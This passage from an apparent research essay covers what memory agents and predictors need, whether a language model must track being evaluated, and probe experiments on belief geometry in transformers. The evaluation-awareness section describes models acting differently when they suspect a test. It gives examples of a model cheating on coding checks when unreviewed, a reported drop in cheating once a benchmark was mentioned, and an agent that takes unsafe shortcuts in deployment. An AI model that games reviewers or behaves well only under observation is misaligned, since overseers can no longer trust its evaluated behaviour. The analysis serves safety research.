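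However, average regret is not very sensitive to rare cases. If a distinction matters in only one draw in a hundred, an agent can always ignore it and still keep its average regret to about 0.004 or less at this margin. Nayebi also states explicitly that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish histories that its goals never require it to tell apart.

Even the distinctions that the bets cover are coarse. A bet depends only on whether p is above or below one half, so an agent can bet perfectly without distinguishing a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9. Nayebi proves that this can hold for every future query at once. In the proof's example, all later observations are 0 with probability r, and otherwise they are all 1. The same bets are optimal for any r between 1/2 and 1, so r can't be inferred even from perfect bets on every query. By contrast, a text predictor's loss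 rises whenever its probabilities are wrong.

An agent needs a more precise memory to choose well among more finely spaced bets. Suppose it faces K lotteries with known, evenly spaced chances of winning, and for each one it chooses between entering the lottery and betting on the event. The points at which it switches give an estimate of p, the event's probability. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

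Few real agents place bets like these, but the theorem also applies when an agent must commit to one of two plans and each plan works exactly when the other fails. Applying the theorem to a real agent therefore requires finding such choices in the agent's tasks.

### A world model without a memory

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) also relies on either-or choices. It concerns an agent that always sees the full state of its environment and can pursue goals made up of as many as n successive subgoals. If the agent's success rate on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, then its policy contains an approximate model of the environment, meaning an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′.

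They extract the model by giving the agent goals with two alternatives. To succeed, the agent must take action a in state s many times and end up in s′ either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one alternative. By raising k and noting where the agent switches, one can estimate P. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.075. The goals must be deep, because an agent that has to bring about only the next state can have an optimal policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank roughly as 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

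Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose their actions at random. For these agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent can achieve half the best success rate without knowing P by tossing a coin between the two alternatives.

The world model in the theorem of Richens and colleagues need not be part of the agent's memory of its history. The transition probabilities are the same in every episode, so a network can store them in its weights. The current state contains everything that matters for the environment's future, and the method for extracting the world model varies the goal, not the history. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem while remembering only its progress towards the goal. Richens and colleagues leave open what an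 agent would have to learn about variables it can't see, and Nayebi's memory theorem addresses this question. They also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

### When one action is good enough

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Dude, Where's My State?*, count the distinctions a task requires. They list the histories that could have occurred and the inputs that could still follow. Two histories are equivalent if every allowed sequence of inputs requires the same outputs after both. If there are N classes of equivalent histories, the memory must hold log₂ N bits. They construct these classes like causal states, but use required outputs instead of probabilities.

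In their example, an agent investigating a time-zone bug has explored the program in one of six ways. It now only has to name the file to edit and say which of two kinds of date-time value the code should return. The six histories call for four different answers, so the agent must remember two bits about its history and can forget the rest.

They also ran experiments in which four language models had to recall earlier results, with room for only four of the eight results that might still be needed. When the needed result was missing, the models were right 11.3 percent of the time on average. Restoring it raised accuracy to 100 percent, whereas adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered accuracy to 0. The errors therefore came from the missing information, not the length of the prompt.

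A memory can have enough room and still hold the wrong things. In another task, the memory had space for all 16 results that were still in use. Accuracy was 41 percent when it discarded the least recently used results first, and 93 percent when it kept those 16.

Mehrotra and colleagues' count assumes one correct output for each case, but many tasks accept several. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) addresses such tasks for single decisions. For a given question, a set of histories can share one memory state with a loss of at most ε if and only if one action is within ε of the best action after every history in the set. The similarity of the histories doesn't matter. In the paper's comparison of ways to find evidence in long conversations on a fixed budget, choosing by similarity of content recovered 66 percent of the evidence needed, and a method based on this rule recovered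 83 percent.

When a model acts over several steps, the rule has to apply to plans instead of single actions, because two histories that call for the same reply now may call for different replies later, much like "10" and "01" in the Zero-One-Random process.

Sharing a good action doesn't divide histories into fixed classes as causal states do. Suppose actions A and B are good enough after one history, B and C after a second, and A and C after a third. Any two of these histories share a good action, but no action suits all three. A model that acts well therefore needs at least two memory states, but it doesn't have to distinguish any particular pair of histories, because it can merge any one of the three pairs.

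By the uniqueness theorem, all perfect predictors with the smallest possible memory make the same distinctions between histories. Equally good agents with equally small memories can make different distinctions, so a probe for the difference between the first two histories could succeed on one good agent and fail on another. Proving that every good agent must tell two particular histories apart requires showing that no single action, or no single plan, is good enough after both.

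## When must a model track whether it is being evaluated?

A model has access only to what it has read and written, so it can't directly observe whether it is being evaluated or deployed. At most, it can estimate the probability of evaluation from its history. A model tracks the setting if its states differ between histories that imply different probabilities of evaluation. Whether it must do so depends on what cues the history contains and whether the setting affects what comes next. In the argument below, steps without a citation are derived here.

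### The same history gives the same belief

Suppose an evaluator copies a real conversation, up to the user's latest message, and gives the copy to the same model. The model's state is a function of the history, so it is the same in both cases. Every reply therefore has the same probability, and a probe would read the same values. No model, however capable, can distinguish the copy from the original.

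The model may still suspect that it is being evaluated. The correct probability of evaluation is the fraction of conversations with exactly this text that are copies, and it is the same in a copy as in the original. If one in a hundred is a copy, the probability is 1 percent, and if nine in ten are, it is 90 percent.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between two settings when the histories it sees are similar but not identical. The setting R affects what the model observes, Z, and the model's action A depends on R only through Z. The action therefore can't carry more information about the setting than the observations do: I(A; R) ≤ I(Z; R). If the two settings are equally likely, the total-variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two is at most √(2 I(Z; R)), with the information in nats. If I(Z; R)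 is 0.02 nats, the probability of any given reply can differ by at most 20 percentage points between the settings. At 0.5 nats, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

Developers can make evaluation histories nearly identical to those in real use by having a new model continue real conversations from the point where an earlier model replied. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs that the model suspected an evaluation appeared in these continuations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In traditional alignment evaluations, such signs were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in real use.

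### Evaluation and deployment as two sources

Most evaluations do contain cues. To work out what an ideal reader would make of them, we can treat evaluation and deployment as two sources of text. Simplex describes the data for language models as the result of two steps: first choose a source, such as Reddit, Wikipedia or Python code, then let that source generate the text. A reader has to infer which source is active as well as what hidden state it is in. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, write the probability of a string w from such a mixture as

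Pr(w) = Σ Pr(c) Pr(w | c), summed over the sources c.

Evaluation and deployment fit this formula if each text belongs to one setting from beginning to end.

Suppose 1 percent of texts come from evaluations, and some cues are ten times likelier in evaluations than in deployment. Suppose also that the cues are independent within each setting, so that seeing one doesn't make another more or less likely there. Before any cue, the odds of evaluation are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies them by ten:

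- after one cue, the odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent
- after two cues, 100 to 99, or about 50 percent
- after three cues, 1,000 to 99, or about 91 percent

The absence of a cue is also evidence. If a cue appears in half of all evaluations and in 5 percent of deployments, its absence multiplies the odds of evaluation by 0.5/0.95, which lowers the probability from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. Cues that always appear together count only once. If every multiple-choice question carries an instruction to answer with a single letter, a reader who sees both should put the probability of evaluation at 9 percent, not the 50 percent that counting them separately would give.

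The starting probability of 1 percent matters as much as the cues. A perfect predictor of its training data starts from the share of evaluations in that data, which may differ from their share among conversations after release. If half of the training texts were evaluations, a single cue would raise the probability to 91 percent.

Riechers and colleagues point out that sources also differ in how quickly a reader can tell them apart. In one of their toy examples, one source writes about Mr. Dursley and the other about Mr. Wonka, so the first surname identifies the source. Sources that use the same tokens but forbid different sequences can take longer to distinguish. If two sources differ only in how likely each sequence is, as two biased coins do, the reader approaches certainty without ever reaching it. A marker that occurs only in evaluation files would therefore identify an evaluation as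 soon as it appeared, while a slightly tidier style of question would provide gradual evidence but never certainty.

Trained networks adjust to an uncertain source, at least on artificial data. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of coin tosses. Each sequence used one coin, drawn from a set with evenly spaced biases. With 29 such coins, an ideal reader who sees one head should raise the probability of another head from 0.5 to about 0.66. If the coin is in fact fair, the reader's expected loss rises from 1 bit to about 1.07 bits before falling again. The transformers' losses closely followed the predicted curves, including the early rise. These results cover only sequences like those in training, and a matching loss doesn't show how a network stores information about the coin.

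### When the probability changes the forecast

A predictor has to keep the probability of evaluation only if it affects the forecast of later text. The argument has five steps.

1. Let π be the probability of evaluation given the history h, computed by Bayes' rule as above.
2. The mixture formula of Riechers and colleagues implies that the correct forecast of any later text w is an average over the two settings: Pr(w | h) = π Pr(w | h, evaluation) + (1 − π) Pr(w | h, deployment).
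3. Take a second history h′ that gives a different probability π′ but the same forecasts within each setting. The two overall forecasts then differ by (π − π′) times the difference between the evaluation forecast and the deployment forecast.
4. If later text is the same in both settings, this difference is zero for every w, and h and h′ belong to the same causal state. Otherwise they belong to different ones.
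5. As shown earlier for recurrent networks, a perfect predictor must give different memories to histories in different causal states. It must therefore track π between h and h′ if later text differs between the settings.

For example, suppose that 60 percent of evaluation texts end with a score, compared with 10 percent of deployment texts. The probability that the current text will end with a score is then about 15 percent after one cue, 35 percent after two and 55 percent after three, so the model must store a different memory for each of the three histories. If a score and everything else still to come were equally likely in both settings, the model could store the same memory for all three.

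If the forecasts within each setting also differ between the histories, a perfect predictor needs their weighted average but may not need π itself. For example, one history might give evaluation and deployment equal weight, with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.2, while another gives them weights of 1/4 and 3/4, with forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2. Both averages are 0.3. If the averages agree for all later text, the two histories share a causal state, even though evaluation is twice as likely after the first.

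Later text will seldom be exactly the same in both settings, because the habits that produced the first cues tend to produce more. A perfect predictor of transcripts from both settings will therefore nearly always have to track the setting. But a very good predictor could lack the distinction. When 1 percent of texts are evaluations, the identity of the source carries only 0.056 nats of information, so losing it once adds at most 0.056 nats of loss, on average, over the rest of a text. A transformer could also leave the cues unprocessed in its stored keys and values until it needs them.

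### When the setting changes the best action

A pretrained predictor has to forecast what both evaluation and deployment produce, whereas a model trained by reward has to choose its own replies. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, the predictor tracks the coupled process, while the reward-trained model needs to track only what its actions depend on. The same request can call for the same reply in both settings, even if the transcripts look quite different. In that case the theorem of Yamin and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires the two settings to call for incompatible actions.

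Developers often want a model to give the same reply in evaluation and in deployment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in which the company asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model could fully meet this standard without tracking which setting it is in.

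Suppose a model is trained with reward for code that passes automatic checks, and a reviewer looks for shortcuts in only some of the episodes. A shortcut earns more than an honest solution in unreviewed episodes but less in reviewed ones. If the history contains cues about whether an episode is reviewed, a model that uses them can earn more than one that doesn't. The two sources here are reviewed and unreviewed training episodes. Deployment usually has no reward to maximise, so it matters here only if it resembles one kind of episode more than the other.

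Even a model that must tell these episodes apart can remember less than the probability. Suppose the cues and the 1 percent starting probability are as before, but the episodes are "reviewed" rather than "evaluation" episodes. If the wrong choice is equally bad in both kinds of episode, the best action changes when the probability passes one half. The second cue raises it just above that, so the model needs to remember only whether it has seen at least two cues. If the wrong choice is 20 times as bad in a reviewed episode, the best action changes at 1/21, or just under 5 percent, and one cue is enough. If a third action is nearly the best in both kinds of episode, the model could do well without remembering anything.

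In the table, "what follows" means later text for the predictor and the best action for the model trained by reward.

| Cues in the history? | Does what follows differ between the settings? | Pretrained predictor | Model trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Tracking impossible, and of no use | Tracking impossible, and of no use |
| No | Yes | Tracking impossible; the best forecast uses the overall share of evaluations | Tracking impossible; the best action is the one with the highest average reward |
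| Yes | No | Tracking possible but not required | Tracking possible but not required |
| Yes | Yes | Required for perfect prediction, but a nearly perfect predictor may do without | Required if the cues can change the best choice and no single action is good enough in both settings |

A case can move from the second row to the fourth during a conversation, because once the text differs between the settings, that difference is a cue.

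### Exam-like wording and the concept of evaluation

A causal state is a group of histories, and the theory does not label that group with a concept such as "evaluation". A question with four lettered options is usually followed by a letter, whether it comes from a benchmark (a standard set of evaluation questions) or from a student's homework. A model that has registered the format may predict no better by also registering that it is being evaluated, in which case the task requires it to track only the exam-like wording.

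Showing that a model must track more than exam-like wording requires finding histories that share this wording but differ in other cues, and after which what follows still differs. If exam-like wording and evaluations always occurred together in training, the labels "exam-like" and "evaluation" would pick out the same histories, and neither prediction loss nor reward could favour one over the other. The labels would differ only on new kinds of history, which the theorems don't cover. An example is a homework question given to a model that had met such questions only in benchmarks.

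Probes can also mistake benchmark format for evaluation. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe on one language model's activations to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. When chat messages were rewritten as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5 percent of them as evaluations. A second probe, trained on evaluation and ordinary prompts in both formats, made this mistake 7.2 percent of the time. This suggests that the activations contain information beyond format. However, all the conversational evaluation prompts came from a single collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

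Larger models may rely on more than format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small open models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90 percent of the reasons given. Near 12 billion parameters, that share was about 60 percent, and most of the other reasons were remembered benchmarks and reasoning about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not match what it computed, so this is only weak evidence about what the models track.

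For an agent, tracking what the graders are looking for may also matter more than tracking whether it is being evaluated. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that meet warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Naming the evaluation's objective changed the rate a lot, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

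### Distinctions that nothing requires

A model can keep distinctions that its task doesn't require. For example, a chatbot may have learned during pretraining to recognise evaluations, because doing so improved its predictions. It could keep this ability through later training that rewards the same replies whether or not it is being evaluated.

Probes find the distinction in many models. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models the paper covers. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts until models did worse than chance at saying which were evaluations, but probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Both results fit the theory whether or not the task required the distinction, because the theory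 rules out finding it only where the history contains no cues.

### What realistic evaluations change

Evaluators can weaken the cues. If each of the three cues in the earlier example were only 1.2 times as likely in an evaluation as outside one, the three together would raise the probability of an evaluation from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent, instead of 91 percent.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to do this. For example, evaluators can give their simulations the instructions and tool descriptions of a real product. They can also replay a record of real use and add their own request at the end. Before that request, only the choice of record can reveal the evaluation, so almost all the evidence has to come from the request itself.

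*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between cues that come from an artificial environment and cues that come from the task. It notes that task cues may be unavoidable, because many of the risks in question arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet uses these models for. Such a task is strong evidence of an evaluation, however realistic the environment. If someone later gave a model the same task for real, in the same words, the model would have the same grounds for suspicion.

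Training a model on realistic evaluations also changes the starting probability that it is being evaluated. If these evaluations made up half of all ordinary-looking training texts, a perfect predictor of that data would assign a 50 percent probability to being evaluated after any ordinary-looking history. Realism makes this probability the same in evaluation and deployment, but it doesn't make the model confident that it is in deployment.

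### What identical behaviour implies

Suppose a model behaves identically in evaluation and deployment, although the histories contain cues about which is which. If each reply has the same probability after both of two histories, whatever the user says next, then any difference in the model's belief about evaluation has no effect on what it writes after them. The earlier lower bound from behaviour is zero for this pair, so behaviour gives no reason to think the model must distinguish them.

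The model may still distinguish them. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut the share of runs in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34 to 7 percent. For the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, the share fell from 57 to 53 percent, but this small change doesn't show that the model missed the line, since it could have registered it and cheated anyway. The line did affect the newer model's behaviour, though the effect could come from the mention of a benchmark or of measuring behaviour.

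A model that behaves identically on some histories may also behave differently when the cues get stronger. In the earlier example, a model that changes its behaviour only when the probability exceeds 95 percent would act the same with up to three cues, but differently after a fourth raised the probability to 99 percent. Average rates can also hide differences, because a model could refuse 20 percent of requests in each setting but refuse different ones.

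Good behaviour in evaluations alone is even weaker evidence, because it leaves behaviour in deployment unobserved. Santos-Grueiro proves that no finite evaluation can distinguish two policies that agree on every history it covers, even if they act differently elsewhere. For example, an agent has to get past deadly lava, and blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 evaluation layouts but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while another avoids it only when it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Both pass the evaluation. The second agent can fail in deployment without any concept of evaluation, because it only has to detect the guardrails.

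## What have probes found where the correct belief is known?

A probe for evaluation has no exact target, because nobody can compute the correct probability that an ordinary conversation is an evaluation. But when artificial text comes from a machine the experimenter wrote, the update rule gives the correct belief after every history, and the experimenter can check how closely a network's activations match it.

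### A fractal in the residual stream

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, the three-state process described earlier in which each token is a noisy label for the hidden state the machine has just entered. In their version, the machine stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The label is correct with probability 0.85.

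With no history, a reader gives each state a probability of 1/3. After the token A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a second A follows, the belief in the first state rises to about 0.97. If a B follows instead, the belief in the first state falls to 0.36 and the belief in the second rises to 0.59. Every belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the beliefs after all possible histories form a fractal inside it.

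The transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible input and fitted a linear probe from the final layer's residual stream to the correct belief. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so the probe was typically off by about 0.02.

A picture like this could be an artefact, since there are many ways to map 64-dimensional vectors onto a triangle. Three controls address this possibility.

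- **Shuffling.** Shai and colleagues reassigned the correct beliefs to inputs at random. The targets still formed the same fractal, but they no longer had anything to do with the histories. The refitted probe put every input near the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activations carry no information about the target. A linear map with 195 adjustable numbers can't memorise tens of thousands of unrelated points.
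- **Held-out inputs.** They fitted the probe on 20 percent of the inputs and measured its error on the other 80 percent. The error hardly changed. This is a fairly gentle check, because nearly every ten-token string left out shares its last seven tokens with some string used for fitting.
- **Training time.** They repeated the fit at several points during training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the probe's error fell along with the transformer's loss, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the picture.

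The controls show that the match is real, but results on Mess3 can't show that the transformer remembers more than it needs for the next token. The correct probability that the next token is A equals 1/3 + 0.66 (b − 1/3), where b is the belief in the first state, and the same holds for B and C. The correct forecasts therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and any transformer that predicts well has to compute them.

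### Beliefs that the next token doesn't reveal

In the Random-Random-XOR process, for which Goldstein built a transformer by hand, different beliefs can give the same forecast for the next bit. The process repeats triples of two random bits and a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. A reader who knows where each triple starts can have five beliefs. Three of them, held after a complete triple, after a first bit of 0 and after a first bit of 1, give the same forecast because the next bit is random. The other two, held after the second bit, predict the third with certainty. A reader who is still working out where the triples start can have 31 further beliefs, for a total of 36.

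Shai and colleagues trained a transformer of the same design on this process. A probe on the final layer, which needs only the next-token forecast, couldn't recover the 36 beliefs, and neither could a probe on any other single layer. A linear probe did recover them when the vectors from all layers at a position were joined into one.

They then measured the distance between each pair of correct beliefs and the distance between the transformer's representations of them. The R² between the two sets of distances was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Replacing the belief distances with distances between the correct next-token forecasts lowered R² to 0.31. For Mess3, both comparisons gave a good match, as expected.

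A probe that recovers the beliefs also reproduces the distances between them, so the 0.95 adds little evidence beyond the probe's success. The 0.31 matters more, because a transformer that held only its next-token forecasts would have merged many of the 36 beliefs, and no probe could have separated them.

The evidence here is weaker than for Mess3. This process can produce at most 512 different strings of ten tokens, compared with 59,049 for Mess3, and joining the layers gives the probe several times as many inputs. Both increase the risk of overfitting, and the shuffling and held-out controls described above were done on Mess3.

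Even so, the result supports the hypothesis that a trained transformer holds the information relevant to predicting the future somewhere in its layers at each position. Unlike Goldstein's transformer, this one also represented the beliefs linearly.

### How attention replaces a step-by-step update

The update rule is sequential, because the belief after the tenth token depends on the belief after the ninth. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, and a single attention head can only add up contributions from earlier positions. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what a one-layer transformer does instead when it learns Mess3.

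Let S be the current hidden state. Their formula starts from the belief before any evidence and adds one correction for each token so far:

Pr(S) + Σ [Pr(S | token at position s) − Pr(S)], summed over positions s.

Each correction is the change that its token would justify if the reader had seen only that token. Older tokens are weaker evidence about the current state because the machine may have moved since. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step.

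Suppose x is 0.15 and tokens name the state correctly 60 percent of the time. A single A raises the belief in the first state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. This correction shrinks to 0.147 after one step and 0.081 after two. After three As in a row, the formula gives 0.333 + 0.267 + 0.147 + 0.081, or about 0.83, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.79. After a long run of As, the formula approaches 0.93 and the correct belief approaches 0.82. The formula's result is too high because it adds the full 0.267 for each new A, even though the earlier As had already made that A likely.

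The trained transformer followed this scheme closely. Its attention weights hardly depended on which tokens were present and fell with distance at about the predicted rate. The vectors that attention added for the three tokens pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. Just after attention, the residual stream contained the fractal that the sums produce. The second half of the layer, a feed-forward network that works on each position separately, then transformed it into the fractal of correct beliefs.

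Piotrowski and colleagues found both fractals with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most. This method doesn't use the correct beliefs, so the match can't come from fitting a probe to them.

The formula fit best when tokens indicated the state correctly 20 to 60 percent of the time, and gradually worse outside that range. Simple addition must fail when tokens are very reliable. With the settings of the 2024 experiment, the sum would exceed 1 after only two As.

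The theory also predicts that one attention head is too few when x is above one third. The machine then rarely stays in the same state, so an A one step back is evidence against the first state and an A two steps back is evidence for it. The corrections therefore have to alternate in sign, which one head can't do because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. With two heads, the transformer pointed the heads' vectors in opposite directions and used one head for even distances and the other for odd.

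Later positions can't read the output of a transformer's last layer, and here the last layer is the only one, so each position has to work out its belief from the tokens again. A probe can therefore find the correct belief at every position of a transformer that never carries a belief forward.

### Five hidden machines at once

Real text depends on many hidden things, such as its topic, its author and the grammar of the current sentence. The 2026 paper by Shai and colleagues used five parallel generators to test whether transformers keep one large joint belief about all the hidden parts or a separate belief about each. Three of the generators were Mess3 machines with three possible outputs each, and the other two had four. Each token was an integer standing for one of the 432 combinations of outputs, so nothing in the text showed that there were five generators.

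A linear probe recovered all five beliefs, but it could also have done so if the transformer stored a single joint belief, which also contains them. To distinguish the two, Shai and colleagues counted the principal components needed to account for 95 percent of the variance in the activations. The count was about 100 before training and 11 after, close to the 10 dimensions of five separate beliefs. By the same measure, the 242-dimensional joint belief would have needed about 135. A transformer with a residual stream of 480 numbers, enough for the full joint belief, also learned the compact form.

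They also checked whether the five beliefs use different directions. For each generator, they varied its outputs while keeping those of the other four fixed, and noted which directions the activations moved in. The dimensions of the five sets of directions added up to 14, and the sets together spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. Recurrent networks showed the same preference less sharply. One with a hidden vector of 64 numbers used about 16 dimensions.

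Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones so that keeping a separate belief about each of the five generators would lose information. This noise links the beliefs because a replaced token is misleading about all five generators at once.

For example, suppose there are two generators, each equally likely to be in any of three states. A genuine token names both states correctly, but one token in five is random. After one token, each generator has a 0.87 probability of being in its named state. The probability that both are in their named states is 0.82, because if the first name is right, the token is probably genuine, and the second name is probably right too. Two separate beliefs can't represent this dependence, and multiplying them gives 0.75.

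At every noise level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten if no more than about 5 percent of tokens were random. With more noise, the transformers' activations later spread into more dimensions, and their predictions improved.

Two histories can lead to the same five separate beliefs but to different correlations between them. If those correlations change the forecast, a perfect predictor must distinguish the two histories. These transformers seem to have treated such histories as the same early in training, and when there was little noise, they seem never to have fully separated them. The evidence is indirect because it is a count of dimensions, and the directions that carry the remaining 5 percent of the variance could hold some information about correlations. Still, a network that predicts well may lack a distinction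 that the theorem requires. A language model might likewise track whether it is being evaluated, and separately whether the user is an expert, without tracking that the two tend to go together.

Like the Mess3 experiment, this one doesn't test whether the model remembers more than it needs to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues point out that the belief about each generator's state corresponds one to one with the forecast for that generator's next output.

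Evaluation and deployment, unlike these generators, are never both active in the same text. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* describes an experiment with this kind of mixture, where each sequence comes from one of several sources known to the experimenters. They predicted the geometry that beliefs about which source is active and beliefs within each source should form together, and then observed a transformer building it.

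### A variable planted in prose

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text close to ordinary writing instead of integers. A pretrained language model, Gemma-2-2B, generated 400,000 passages of 256 tokens while Jerpelea steered it by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream. The eight vectors used, all unrelated to one another, came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

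Jerpelea arranged the eight vectors in a ring. At each token, the active vector stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. The position on the ring is a hidden state with known dynamics, and it only slightly affects word choice.

Jerpelea computed the correct belief about this state by working out how likely Gemma would have been to write each token under each of the eight vectors, then applying Bayes' rule. This works only if the visible text and the current vector fully determine Gemma's probabilities, so at every token Jerpelea rebuilt Gemma's stored keys and values without steering.

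A new transformer with 110 million parameters, the student, then learned to predict the passages from the text alone. Jerpelea fitted a linear probe on 4,000 passages that the student had not seen and tested it on 1,000 more. There were also two control students. One learned from text steered by the same eight vectors, one at a time, but with each switch going to any of the other seven at random. The other learned from unsteered text. Jerpelea probed all three students on the steered passages with the ring.

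| Reader | R² for the correct belief | How often its likeliest state is the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 1, by definition | 76.2% |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Student trained on random switches | 0.41 | 52% |
| Student trained on unsteered text | low | above chance |

Guessing at random among the eight states would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Even the ideal reader is often wrong, because each token provides only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the state. A state lasts 20 tokens on average, so its tokens provide about 1 to 2 nats in total, less than the 2.1 nats needed to identify one of eight equally likely states.

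The control student was trained on random switches, without the ring, yet a probe recovered the ring-based belief from its activations almost as well as from the other student's. This is because the recent text usually identifies the state after a while, so the ring helps mainly just after a switch, when it narrows the new state down to two neighbours. Jerpelea confirmed this on the opening stretch of each passage, before any switch, where the ring doesn't help and the two students scored the same.

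So most of the 0.49 reflects an ability to recognise which vector has been influencing the recent text, and only about 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the state moves. The two could not have been separated from the score without the control, so a probe that recovers a belief fairly well is weak evidence that the network has learned the process behind that belief.

### Pretrained models that work it out from the prompt

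In all the experiments so far, the experimenter trained the network on the same process they later probed for. A pretrained language model usually has to use the prompt to infer what it is reading. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, without training it on the task. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution.

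They then trained a linear classifier to identify a list's mean from the residual stream, using lists with a standard deviation of 100 and one of nine means from 300 to 700. It was right 87 percent of the time at the lowest layer and 99 percent at the highest, compared with 11 percent for guessing. As the mean increased, the activations moved along a curve instead of a straight line. A classifier that separated 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further from those values, so no single direction represented a higher mean across the whole range.

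The classifier predicts the true mean, not a belief about it. After 100 numbers, a correct belief is within about 10 of the true mean, so the classifier doesn't show whether the activations also contain the right amount of uncertainty.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a more revealing test by suddenly switching the mean to 700 after 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300. The model's predictions soon centred on the new value, but they also became much more spread out and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A Bayesian reader that assumes one distribution produced the whole list would instead average everything it had seen, so after 100 of the new numbers it would still expect a mean of about 336.

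The model clearly doesn't behave like that reader, but its beliefs could still be reasonable, because a reader who expects occasional changes would also adapt quickly. How quickly depends on how often the reader expects them, and in a list with several switches, the model did adapt faster to the later ones. For a pretrained model, then, the experimenter may know exactly how the numbers were generated and still not know which belief is correct, because that depends on the prior the model should have started with.

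In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave the pretrained model Qwen-3-1.7B long strings from hidden Markov models, so it had to infer both the machine that produced each string and that machine's current state. For one three-state machine, they reduced the activations to their main directions and probed for the belief of a reader who knows the machine exactly. With nine directions, the probe did well at the early and late layers. With 243, it was almost perfect from layer 1 onwards, and its outputs formed a noisy version of the expected fractal.

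Yet Dai and colleagues conclude that such models don't carry out the ideal update. When the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were unreliable, the models' predictions came closest to those of a predictor that uses only a short window of recent tokens, even though a longer memory would have lowered the loss.

The two findings are compatible. This machine has three tokens, so there are 243 possible strings of five. If the activations only recorded the last five tokens, 243 directions would be enough to give each string its own. A linear probe could then assign the right belief to each string, because the experimenter supplied the correct beliefs and the probe only had to attach them to recent tokens. Nothing shows that the model stores its input this way.

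### Knowing which variable to look for

All these experimenters knew which variable to look for, and one of Jerpelea's results shows how much that helped. Besides studying the belief, Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens in each of the eight states to see how the states were arranged. At first, the eight averages formed a ring in the right order. But the state just before any given state in the text is always one of its neighbours, so lingering traces of the previous state could have produced that ring.

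Jerpelea therefore recalculated the averages from the start of each passage, before any switch, and the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. A targeted search found it again in another plane, which accounted for 38 percent of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 ways to order eight states on a ring, but it ranked near the middle for both control students. Someone who didn't know the true order could have run the same search, but some order always fits best, and they would have had no way to tell that this one was meaningful.

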